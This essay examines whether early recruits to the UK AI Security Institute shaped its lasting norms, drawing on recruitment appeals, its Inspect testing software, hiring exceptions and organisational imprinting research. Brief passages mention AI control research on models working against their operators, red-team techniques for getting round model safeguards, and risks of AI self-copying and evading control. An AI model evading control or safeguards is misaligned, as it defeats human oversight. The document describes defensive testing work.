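# Joining a new AI safety institute early to shape its norms

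## What the recruiters said, and the argument behind it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and researches how to make them safer. It began in 2023 as a small team with £100 million to spend and almost no AI researchers. Over the following year, its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, and a few colleagues asked some of the most sought-after people in the field to leave AI companies and universities for government jobs.

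The argument for accepting an offer like that is familiar. An organisation a few months old has no settled norms for whom it hires, what it tests, what it publishes or how it deals with companies, and it hasn't settled which problems to work on. The first people to join help decide both, and later arrivals inherit the result. If that is right, a year at the start could count for more than a year in a better-paid job where other people made those decisions long ago.

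### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the UK government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The next month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, got each of them to agree to let the Taskforce examine new models before release. The government appointed Hogarth as chair on 18 June. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it promised him the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines.

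The team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and on 1 and 2 November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Hogarth (2024) writes in *AI Safety Institute*, the third of four progress reports, that 28 countries signed a declaration there on the risks of AI, and that nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release.

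That same month the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2023) made the body permanent and named the existing research team as its "initial core". It also promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. People who signed up in the summer of 2023 were joining a taskforce, and according to the paper, Sunak announced only in late October that it would become a long-lived body. The department also said the institute would not be a regulator, certify models as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them, so its staff would have to rely on evidence, advice and persuasion for any influence.

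### The appeal, from June 2023 to May 2024

Hogarth's first call went out in June 2023, as an article in *The Times*, a thread on Twitter and a short online form. In the thread, he sought AI specialists and safety researchers to "build out state capacity in AI safety" (the government's own ability to understand a problem and act on it) and "help shape the future of AI policy". The form included questions about experience in testing and training language models and in studying their effects on society, along with a request for ideas about what else the Taskforce should do. That request is slight evidence that the agenda was still open to additions.

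The most enthusiastic outside endorsement came a few weeks later from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely. Mowshowitz wrote that joining the Taskforce was "the highest leverage opportunity currently available", except perhaps for founding a large organisation. He argued that talent was the bottleneck and that the Taskforce had only until the November summit to establish its credibility. He also warned, "We likely only get one shot at this." The reasoning in the discussion that followed was that if the Taskforce failed, opponents would point to the failure whenever anyone proposed something similar, and the sponsors would have no political capital left to answer them. One reader replied that circumstances change and that more such efforts might come eventually. Another pointed out that the government was likely to lose office within about a year, as it did.

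The one-chance claim is hard to assess because the Taskforce did not fail. It is also a claim about whether the institution would survive, so a person could accept it completely, join to help the institution survive, and still have no particular influence on its character.

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published Hogarth's first progress report on 7 September. Hogarth described the team as a "start-up inside government". Of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in the department that housed it, only one was a frontier AI researcher in June. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had put a PhD on hold in April to join. Hogarth said Rajkumar had "materially influenced" much of the UK's investment in AI safety, and added, "We need more Nitarshans!" He wrote that the researchers who had since arrived came for the chance to "fundamentally alter society's approach to tackling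 risks at the frontier of AI".

Rajkumar is the best example in the recruiting literature of what one early person can do. But it is a single case, chosen by someone who was hiring, and it concerns government policy and spending more than team culture. The same report ended with a caveat to the start-up comparison, which was that the Taskforce would follow the same Treasury spending controls, conflict-of-interest policy and rules on later employment as the rest of the department.

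In the second report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) released on 30 October, Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of frontier AI experience. The total had risen from 3 in June to 50 after eleven weeks and then to 150. Even so, persuading leading researchers to join had been the hardest part of the job. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

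By February 2024 the tone had changed, and Hogarth was presenting future colleagues as a reason to join. He announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield were joining as research directors, and invited readers who thought these were "the sort of experts I would love to work with" to apply. The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Some of the vacancies involved creating a new team. In January the institute had advertised four posts whose descriptions opened with "build and lead a team", including the leads for testing cyber misuse and loss of control over AI systems.

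In the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth counted more than 30 technical researchers. The team had first built state capacity, Hogarth wrote, and would now "ship", meaning deliver test results, software and reports, though Hogarth insisted that the building was far from over. But someone who answered the report's appeal for recruits would have found a research leadership, a published approach to testing and a software platform already in place, none of which existed when the first call went out eleven months earlier.

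### Why Leung and Irving said yes

Two of the most senior recruits have publicly explained why they joined. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 and later became the institute's chief technology officer. According to a profile by TIME correspondent Perrigo, Leung accepted a large pay cut for the opportunity to shape how AI systems are governed. Leung argued that such decisions belong with a body that represents the public, which by definition rules out the companies that develop the models.

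*Why I joined AISI* gives two reasons for Irving's move. The first is that safety was progressing too slowly relative to AI. Every existing technical approach still had milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and work on many of the known problems had already taken years. Irving thought governments could help by making the risks public and by making it easier for competing companies to choose caution. The second is that too few people were doing this coordination work. Safety research was short of staff everywhere, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. Irving therefore expected to have a much larger impact at AISI than on a company's safety team, and all but one of the people Irving consulted about the move agreed.

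Irving also recalled asking during the interviews what there would be to work on, since evaluations were already covered. Irving was asked in return, "What do you think?" and filled a whiteboard with topics. This is the clearest sign in any of these accounts that a new arrival could choose a direction. But Irving was joining at research director level, with about eight years in machine learning, and an institute of any age might well let such a person choose.

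### What the recruiters did not claim

Hogarth, Leung and Irving promised recruits influence over AI policy and a part in building state capacity. None of them claimed in these reports, adverts and interviews that early staff would have a disproportionate say in the institute's culture. The argument that early joiners set the norms is a reconstruction, though a candidate could fairly read it into the offer as a reason to join.

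Some of the wording comes close to saying that early staff would shape the institute's norms. *UX Engineer*, a Department for Science, Innovation & Technology job advert that closed in August 2024, called on technical talent to "build the institute from the ground up" and to "help shape AI safety at an international level". The job was to design the screens that researchers use when they test models, so this wording probably shouldn't be given too much weight. In *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, and Leung recalled a time when there was "no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be". If there was no playbook, somebody had to write one, and the institute's staff are the obvious candidates, but Ilott and Leung left that inference to the reader.

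Later adverts offered similar influence. When AISI advertised for a research director in 2025, it offered a part in setting the whole organisation's technical agenda and in raising standards of hiring and culture. Under the argument, almost exactly this influence is reserved for early joiners, but here it came with a senior post two years after the founding. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, still listed the opportunity to shape its research team among its attractions. Recruiters make such offers at every stage of an organisation's life, so they are weak evidence that the first year was special.

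The reasons Leung and Irving gave do not depend on being early either. If public bodies ought to make decisions about AI, and technical work near policy has too few senior people, a researcher could have joined for those reasons in 2026. Irving evidently thinks so. On leaving the institute that year, Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that the original reasons still held and invited experienced researchers to take over the job.

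In Australia, supporters outside the government made the claim about early staff explicitly. When the country's AI safety institute began hiring, with most applications closing in January 2026, they argued that its early work would establish its reputation and direction for years to come. They added that Australia had few qualified people, so each early hire would be harder to replace.

### The four premises

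Put together from these pieces, the argument for joining AISI early needs four things to be true:

1. Early joiners, the people who started in 2023 or 2024, had real discretion over the institute's norms and direction.
2. What they settled lasts, including after they have left.
3. The particular person made a difference, compared with whoever else would have taken the post.
4. The gain was larger than what that person would have achieved in an established role, such as a post on an AI company's safety team, at a university or in a long-standing government department.

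A weakness in any one of these reduces the early joiner's overall impact. Suppose an early joiner persuades the institute to publish its testing methods, and the practice survives for five years. If the next candidate on the list would have won the same argument a year later, the joiner has added only one year of openness. If the practice lapses when a new director arrives, even one year may be an overestimate. Discretion and permanence also don't guarantee that the effect is good, since a founding team can entrench its mistakes as firmly as its good practices.

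The recruiters said more about some of the four than others. They offered a fair amount of discretion, from the team-building posts to Irving's whiteboard, within the ordinary rules of the civil service. On permanence, they offered the institution money and a mandate, which don't guarantee that any habit within it will last. The interface designer's contract was for 12 to 24 months, so at least some early joiners could expect to leave before anyone knew which habits had lasted.

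Hogarth's statements suggest opposite answers about whether the individual mattered. In an interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), published on the same day as the first progress report, he said that neither the budget nor competition from technology companies had been a barrier to hiring, because a community of researchers had been waiting for a chance at this kind of public service. Seven weeks later, he said that persuading such people was the hardest challenge of all. Each recruit added little if others were waiting who would have done much the same in the post, but a lot if the posts were hard to fill. Both may have been true at different levels, with plenty of capable applicants for engineering jobs but very few people who could do Irving's.

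Only Irving directly compared joining AISI with taking an established role. He favoured AISI, but on grounds of scarcity and public purpose. Someone persuaded by his comparison has a good reason to join and doesn't need the first two premises.

### Leverage and capital

All four premises concern career leverage, which is how much a person's work affects the outcomes they care about, per year of work, compared with their next best job. Career capital is a separate benefit, meaning the skills, reputation and contacts that a job gives a person for later jobs. In 2023 the offer was strong on leverage but poor on career capital. Hogarth conceded in the second progress report that the prestige and opportunities to learn at leading AI organisations were "a huge draw", and the only advantage he offered in response was the mission.

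That gap narrowed as the institute hired more people. By February 2024 a recruit could expect to learn from well-known researchers, and in 2026 Irving was telling people early in their careers that there were few better places to combine a public mission with cutting-edge research and good mentors. The chance to shape the institute and the career benefit of working there probably peak at different times. A new institution has the most left to decide when it has the least reputation, so the recruits with the best chance of shaping AISI were also taking the biggest career risk. A professor on leave or an established researcher can bear that risk more easily than someone in a first job, who is also less likely to have much say on arrival.

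## Who joined, and what they were able to decide

The research staff grew from one person in June 2023 to 23 by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. For the first eight months, the group was small enough for one researcher's views to count. But some researchers had far more say than others, only partly because they arrived early.

### Who took the offer

Leung and Irving were the best-known arrivals from AI companies. Leung had led work at OpenAI on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported in September 2023 that it also had researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft, and at the AI safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

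Three academics took senior roles. Yarin Gal became the first research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. Chris Summerfield, also from Oxford, joined in early 2024 to lead the work on AI's effects on society. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped the Taskforce plan its research before the Bletchley summit. Computer Weekly called his role consultative.

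Others had not finished their doctorates, including Nitarshan Rajkumar and Herbie Bradley, a Cambridge PhD student who stayed from summer 2023 to October 2024. Bradley reports helping to build the team, advising on AI policy, organising the summit and researching evaluations. Xander Davies chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. By May 2026 Davies, at 25, was leading a red team, a group that attacks AI models to find holes in their safeguards, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times.

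Hogarth aimed his appeals at researchers, but career civil servants took some of the most influential posts. Oliver Ilott, the director, had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Nate Burnikell had been on the civil service's graduate scheme and worked on the programme that housed Ukrainian refugees. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was the Taskforce's head of safety before it became AISI, and later set the institute's research strategy and led its technical teams. Researchers who joined hoping to choose the institute's direction would have shared that choice with officials like these.

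### Decisions that lead back to a person

When Irving filled the whiteboard with possible topics, most of AISI's technical work was already testing models for dangerous capabilities. Irving chose to spend most of his time on safety cases instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model is too weak to cause severe harm, capability tests can provide most of the evidence. Once a model is strong enough to cause such harm, the developer needs some other reason to believe that it won't. Irving set out to identify possible reasons and the gaps in them.

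AISI started a safety case team shortly after Irving arrived and later split it into several teams. One line of work was AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its operators. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had such defences at the time, so researchers simulated the defences and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring of this kind, though Irving doesn't claim that AISI's research led them to do so.

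In January 2024, three months before Irving started, techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, listed foundational safety research among AISI's three priorities. So he didn't create the opening for this work, but he did decide what kind of research it would be, which was still a good deal of discretion for someone who had not yet started the job.

The software AISI uses to run its tests also began with one person. JJ Allaire, who founded the company behind RStudio, a popular program for data analysis, built a testing tool called Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions with target answers, a "solver" that controls how the model works towards its answer, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Researchers can swap these parts between tests. For example,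 AISI staff have packaged their techniques for getting round a model's safeguards as solvers, so a colleague can add one to an existing test without rewriting it.

AISI released Inspect's code publicly in May 2024. A year later it was using Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had adopted it, and more than 100 outsiders had contributed code. In a statement the AI Security Institute published in 2026, Allaire said he created Inspect so that governments, researchers and companies could work together on testing. It is less clear who decided to give the software away. That decision was unusual for a government body and made the wider adoption possible.

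A third case concerns hiring. British civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition, a rule enforced by an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission. By law, it can make exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the regulator in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The two bodies devised "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of specialists without open competition if the jobs were of an agreed type and the candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, raised the number of exceptions allowed to AISI's department and then extended the method to other organisations.

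Peter Wallich, a former risk adviser at AISI, argued in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that well-meant hiring practices, such as hiding candidates' names and using standardised panels, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. His argument suggests that AISI was trying to avoid this problem.

Class approvals are good evidence that staff at a new body can change how it works, and even how other bodies work. It probably helped that AISI was new, because its parent department argued partly that it had to set up a team quickly. An old department filling a vacancy could hardly have made that argument. But the change can't be credited to any one person. Leung, commenting for the institute, said "we devised a process", and the regulator had to agree to every step.

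Irving had a smaller part in the AI summit in Seoul. Within days of his arrival in April 2024, officials asked him to check the technical details of the commitments that companies would sign there. Sixteen companies signed in May, promising to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Irving had remarkable access for someone in his first week, but by his own account he was helping to get the wording right after someone else had decided what the companies should promise.

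Rajkumar is given more credit than any other individual. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* says he co-founded the institute and co-created both the summit and the UK's supercomputing programme. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that when he left in August 2024, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, said few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress. Farewell messages tend to be generous, but Hogarth had been saying much the same for a year. Rajkumar's position was unusual, however, because he advised the Secretary of State directly and was in the department before Hogarth arrived. A research engineer who answered Hogarth's advert a few months later also joined early, but without that access to a minister.

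In Irving's experience, friction with the rest of government mostly fell over time, because people who used their freedom to get results then received more of it. The Commission also describes AISI's hiring powers as "earned autonomy". If that's the usual pattern, the first recruits had the least permission to decide questions when the most were still open, and some of their work went into winning freedoms that later staff would use.

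### What was settled before most of them arrived

Ministers had already chosen the main task, evaluating the risks of frontier models, and the summit was the deadline. When Hogarth published his first report in September 2023, the team had eight weeks left. It planned demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and the unpredictability of AI progress. In February 2024, Hogarth said AISI's tests would cover misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of models' safeguards, which largely overlapped with the earlier list. Leung arrived in October, and Summerfield and Irving came after the summit, so most of the list was in place before three of the institute's best-known recruits could influence it.

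The companies also decided a good deal. In June 2023 Sunak announced that they would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reports that a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the phrase meant. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. With the weights, researchers could examine a model from the inside instead of only putting questions to it. The companies refused to consider it, because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from hostile states, and if one government got them, others would ask. It soon became clear that the government's intended tests would work through an ordinary chat interface. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it.

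That left the worry that companies would watch the tests, since the models ran on their computers. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and to let individual testers stay anonymous, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models. For example, they ask about a harmless virus, because a model that can give expert help with it could also help with a dangerous one.

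Officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them for deeper access. A handful of people adopted this norm, a settled way of dealing with companies, in the institute's first months. It is weak support for the early-joiner argument, because they adopted it for lack of legal power to demand anything, and it's hard to see how different people would have obtained the weights. Irving made a similar point to TIME, saying that such a relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". He also said that AISI would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them.

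A defender of the early-joiner argument can reply that ministers and companies set the limits and let staff decide what to do within them. Sunak could promise that Britain would test models, but somebody had to decide what a good test of bioweapons risk looks like. Perrigo (2024), in *Jade Leung*, names designing and overseeing the tests as Leung's key responsibility, alongside hiring. This reply seems right, and it suggests that early staff had more control over the institute's norms than over its direction. They decided how AISI tests models, what software it uses to do so, and how it hires specialists. Apart from Irving's agenda, there is much less evidence that they chose which problems it worked on.

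### Whether another good hire would have done the same

Someone else could probably have filled most of the technical posts and done much the same. The team's combined experience tripled in seven weeks in the autumn of 2023. In the second progress report, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join" without the Taskforce's knowledge. An engineer who turned down a job then would have delayed some work by a few weeks or months, but the institute would probably have the same habits today.

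The senior posts look different. Hogarth recalls that in July 2023 a potential recruit doubted the Taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". AISI hired Irving in December, then waited until April for him to start while he travelled, wandered around London and worked on a problem in formal mathematics. An institute with an equally good candidate available might not have waited, although the delay also suggests that missing four months of the founding period did not matter very much. Irving joined because he thought technical work close to policy was especially short of senior researchers, which also suggests that a replacement would have been hard to find.

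The individual decisions also vary in how much they depended on who made them. Many competent technical readers could have checked the Seoul wording. Anyone responsible for hiring at AISI would eventually have run into the open-competition rule and gone to the Commission, though perhaps with a less ambitious request. Inspect is the most likely to have depended on one person. The institute needed testing software and would have built or bought some without Allaire, but he had spent years making tools that many researchers chose to use. A less experienced developer might well have produced something that only AISI used.

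Two early departures give some evidence of how much depended on who joined. Krueger went back to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating the social harms of AI, had an even shorter stay. Hogarth announced her appointment on 30 October 2023, and by 5 February 2024 he had written that she and the institute would "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. In the same report he named Summerfield to lead the work on society. AISI thus kept working on the subject after losing the person it had first recruited for it, which suggests that the institution set the direction. The approach may have depended more on the person in charge. Chowdhury had organised a large public event at which volunteers attacked AI models, while Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist. AISI later published a study of how far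 chatbots can shift people's political opinions, but nobody can know whether it would have run the same study under Chowdhury.

Neither case supports the idea that joining early is enough. A short stay can still be worthwhile. Krueger's six months covered the Taskforce's research planning, and Allaire produced Inspect on a sabbatical. People seem to have influence when they are there while a decision is open and leave behind something that others will use.

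### Who chose the choosers

Critics questioned the recruits' backgrounds before the institute existed. In October 2023 The Citizens (2023), a journalistic non-profit, objected that the Taskforce had too many ties to technology companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, whose funders have supported much of the research on extreme AI risks. The Citizens counted about $2.3 million in funding for Krueger from such sources. It argued that focusing on a distant catastrophe suits large companies because it distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms and disinformation. It also asked why the Taskforce had not chosen experts "with a different outlook". The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, noted similar complaints about the summit's "narrow cast list".

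The investigation offers little evidence about the staff. Of the four people it examined, only Krueger worked with the research team. Clifford, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sat on the advisory board. The Taskforce's own account of its hiring is stronger evidence for the critics. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI all have researchers who worry about extreme risks, and a team that grows by friends urging friends to apply will tend to draw on one circle.

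The department did not answer Byline Times' questions about the findings of *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). The government's existing position was that appointments followed the normal conflict-of-interest policy and that Hogarth and the department were responsible for dealing with his interests. Hogarth did sell his stake in Anthropic after joining, which turned out to cost him a great deal. But the complaint was also about beliefs, and conflict-of-interest rules deal with money.

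The Taskforce's actions are a better reply. It included harm to society among its summit demonstrations and brought in the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, to help develop social evaluations. In February 2024 Hogarth quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about extreme risks, welcoming the institute because the field needed "hard data". Chowdhury's involvement would have been the most convincing reply if she had stayed.

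The dispute is awkward for supporters of early joining. If the first recruits did set a public body's norms, then choosing them was a political decision, and people who worry about other harms can fairly complain that nobody consulted them. If ministers set the direction and staff only carried it out, that complaint is much weaker, but so is the reason for joining early. Class approvals make the question more pressing because they take some appointments out of open competition. The Commission requires interviews, monitors how AISI uses the approvals and publishes the senior appointments. Those safeguards protect against favouritism and weak candidates, but they wouldn't bring in anyone with a different view of which AI risks matter.

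## Whether what early staff set has lasted

Early joiners contributed to Inspect, the hiring exceptions and the work on safety cases. For the argument for joining early to work, these also have to outlast the circumstances they began in, and preferably continue after the people who began them leave. Those circumstances have already changed a fair amount, with two changes of prime minister, a new name and three directors in the institute's first three years.

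### Why founding features might stick

Sociologists call the general idea imprinting. It goes back to a 1965 essay by Arthur Stinchcombe, who noticed that organisations of a given type often keep the structure that was normal when the type first appeared. He offered three reasons: the old structure may still be the best one for the job, people inside the organisation may have interests and beliefs tied to it, or the organisation may face no competition strong enough to force a change. The third fits a government institute rather well, since a rival that tested models better would not bankrupt AISI.

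In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more narrowly, as a process in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short, sensitive period and keeps them even after the surroundings have changed a great deal. On this definition, founders are only one source of the imprint, alongside economic conditions and the institutions of the time, so a habit can last for decades without any early employee being responsible for it. AISI's reliance on voluntary access to models, which it adopted because it lacked legal power, is probably an example. Marquis and Tilcsik also allowed for later sensitive periods, such as a major reorganisation. If they are right, someone who joins during such a period in year five could shape norms as much as someone who joined in year one.

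### The Stanford start-ups

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tried to measure founders' lasting influence on their companies. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan) used the project's first 100 firms to trace how founders' ideas about employment shaped later personnel practice. By the time of *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), the project covered 173 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Each had at least ten employees, and the typical firm was six years old when researchers first visited.

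The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether there had been "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. They then coded the answers on three dimensions:

- **Attachment:** whether people stay for love of the company, for interesting work or for money.
- **Selection:** whether the firm hires for immediate skills, long-term potential or cultural fit.
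- **Control:** whether peers, professional standards, formal procedures or the boss keep the work on track.

Most of the recognisable answers fell into five of the 36 possible combinations. The most common was the "engineering" model, in which a firm offers interesting work, hires for immediate skills and relies on peers for control. The 2023 Taskforce sounds more like the "star" model, in which a firm hires elite people for their potential, gives them challenging work and leaves them fairly free to do it.

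*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) found that the later chief executive's model was the same as the founder's in 94 of 156 firms, or 60%. This slightly overstates imprinting, because 48 of the 94 fitted none of the five models at either date. Of the 86 firms that began with a recognisable model, 46 (53%) kept it. Six of the 13 firms that began with the star model kept it.

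Firms also tended to change less when the founder was still in charge. In the subset of firms that Baron and colleagues analysed, 57% of those led by a founder had changed on none of the three dimensions, compared with 23% of those where someone else had taken over. But the researchers had found earlier that the founder's original model predicted how much management and administration a firm had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. That is good evidence that founders' early ideas can shape an organisation even after its leaders have stopped believing in them.

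Staff turnover averaged about 13% a year and was higher in firms that had changed their model. Baron and colleagues put the gap between firms with no change and firms that had changed on all three dimensions at about 4 percentage points. That looks too low, because they modelled the square root of turnover and then squared the coefficient without including the equation's constant. Including it makes the gap about 14 points. The extra departures seem to have come mainly from the longest-serving employees.

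The 2001 analysis couldn't date the changes, so high turnover might have caused a change of model instead of following from it. Hannan and colleagues addressed this by tracking the firms afterwards, up to June 2001. Changing the founder's model roughly tripled the risk of failure, whereas bringing in an outside chief executive made no appreciable difference by itself. Only 28 firms failed, so the exact multiple is unreliable, and some hidden problem could have led a firm both to change its model and to fail. Changing the model had no clear effect on whether a firm went public.

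### What carries over to a public body

The Stanford researchers studied founders and chief executives, whose closest counterparts at AISI are Hogarth, Ilott and the ministers who set it up. The researchers did not measure what the fifth or thirtieth employee contributed, and most early joiners at AISI were more like those employees. A research engineer who arrived in 2024 resembles the people whom the Silicon Valley founders hired to suit their model.

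The other difference is who can order a change and who suffers if it goes badly. A chief executive who abandons the founder's model may lose the company, whereas a minister can redirect AISI with an announcement and will still be a minister if half the researchers resign. Hannan and colleagues list earlier research on disruptive change in newspapers, hospitals, wineries, airlines, colleges and radio stations, among others, and most of those researchers thought their results supported the theory. None of the listed studies concerns a government agency, so applying the theory to AISI takes some guesswork.

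Staff's ability to leave probably helps protect AISI's founding norms, as it did at Silicon Valley firms in the 1990s, where engineers could easily move to a nearby company. AISI's technical staff could earn more in AI companies, so a minister who wanted to keep the testing but scrap the conditions that attracted the testers would soon have trouble retaining staff. This protection lasts only while ministers want the work these staff do.

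### Four shocks

In July 2024 Labour replaced the Conservative government that had founded the institute, and the new ministers kept it. That November Ilott and Leung reported that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year. They also welcomed a government plan to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they expected to give it more power and independence. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still has no legal power to make companies share models.

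The renaming in February 2025 looked more serious. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) reported that the institute would stop watching for risks to society and no longer seemed to focus on loss of control over AI. The government announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth insisted that the focus had been on security from the start. That was only partly true, since AISI had invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in public services. A month later, the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich, who had just left the equivalent American institute, described the change as only branding in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025).

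The research areas that the AI Security Institute lists in late 2026 settle part of this disagreement. They correspond to Ilott and Leung's account of November 2024 as follows.

| November 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Cyber misuse |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Not among the examples listed |
| Autonomous agents | Autonomy, including self-copying and evading control |
| Safeguards | Safeguards |
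| Safety cases | Alignment; control |
| Impacts on society | Human influence; societal resilience |

The later list gives only examples, so the gap in the second row doesn't show that work on chemical and biological misuse has ended.

Meyer's reading was wrong about loss of control. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published the text as an open letter the next day. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives the passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. In it the directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knew whether AI might eventually do this with no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that Burnham, at the same hearing, called for countries to agree that humans must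 always retain control. Loss of control had been on the Taskforce's agenda before the first summit, and the institute was still raising it with a prime minister two governments later, after "safety" had been removed from its name.

Research on society survived in a narrower form, with persuasion and resilience still on the list but bias removed. Someone who joined in 2023 to study bias in public services would have seen ministers rule out the subject in a press statement, while a colleague studying persuasion could continue. Here too, ministers had more say over direction than staff did.

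The changes of director seem to have mattered less. Ilott's successors were Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, and then Henry de Zoete, a technology investor who had advised a prime minister on AI. The main research areas and the practice of testing before release continued under all three. The Stanford results would suggest this, because replacing the leader did much less damage there than changing the model for running the organization.

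In July, after Burnham's arrival, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for AISI would pass from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce to promote growth and the use of AI in public services, and the announcement cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. The government had cited the same model when it appointed Hogarth three years earlier. British governments evidently favour small, empowered units of this kind, so AISI's start-up manner may owe as much to Whitehall fashion as to its first staff.

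By late 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024, and £66 million a year in funding. It was still testing models before release. Several other national institutes were using Inspect.

### The founders have mostly not left

This is a good record but a weak test of imprinting, because many of the people who set the norms are still there to defend them. Hogarth is still chair, Leung is vice-chair, Summerfield is a research director, and Burnikell, who signed the letter to Burnham, is chief strategy officer. AISI therefore resembles the Stanford firms whose founders had stayed, which were the least likely to have changed.

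Irving's departure in 2026 is a better test of whether early choices last. Control and alignment, which grew out of the safety case work, remain on AISI's list of research areas, and AISI has since recruited Pawan Mudigonda from Google DeepMind as a research director. But a research programme can run for a year or two on existing staff and plans, so it is too soon to say whether Irving's choice of direction will last.

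Ordinary turnover will eventually provide a better test. Baron and colleagues calculated that a firm losing 13% of its staff each year would keep 57% of an original cohort after four years and 43% after six. At 26% a year, it would keep fewer than 30% after four years and 16% after six. Some early joiners had short contracts, so AISI's first cohort may well shrink at the faster rate. If AISI still publishes its test software and uses its unusual hiring methods around 2030, under people who never worked with the founders, the second premise will have much stronger support than it can have now.

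### Seventeen days without access

An institute can lose the ability to apply its norms even if it keeps them all. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and the aim was to secure American systems first.

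Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American developers could again give the British early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the reversal.

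AISI kept its testers, software and methods throughout. It could still examine any model on public sale, but Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. The relationship that early staff had built with the companies worked without legal force and lasted through two changes of British prime minister. A request from a third party then interrupted it.

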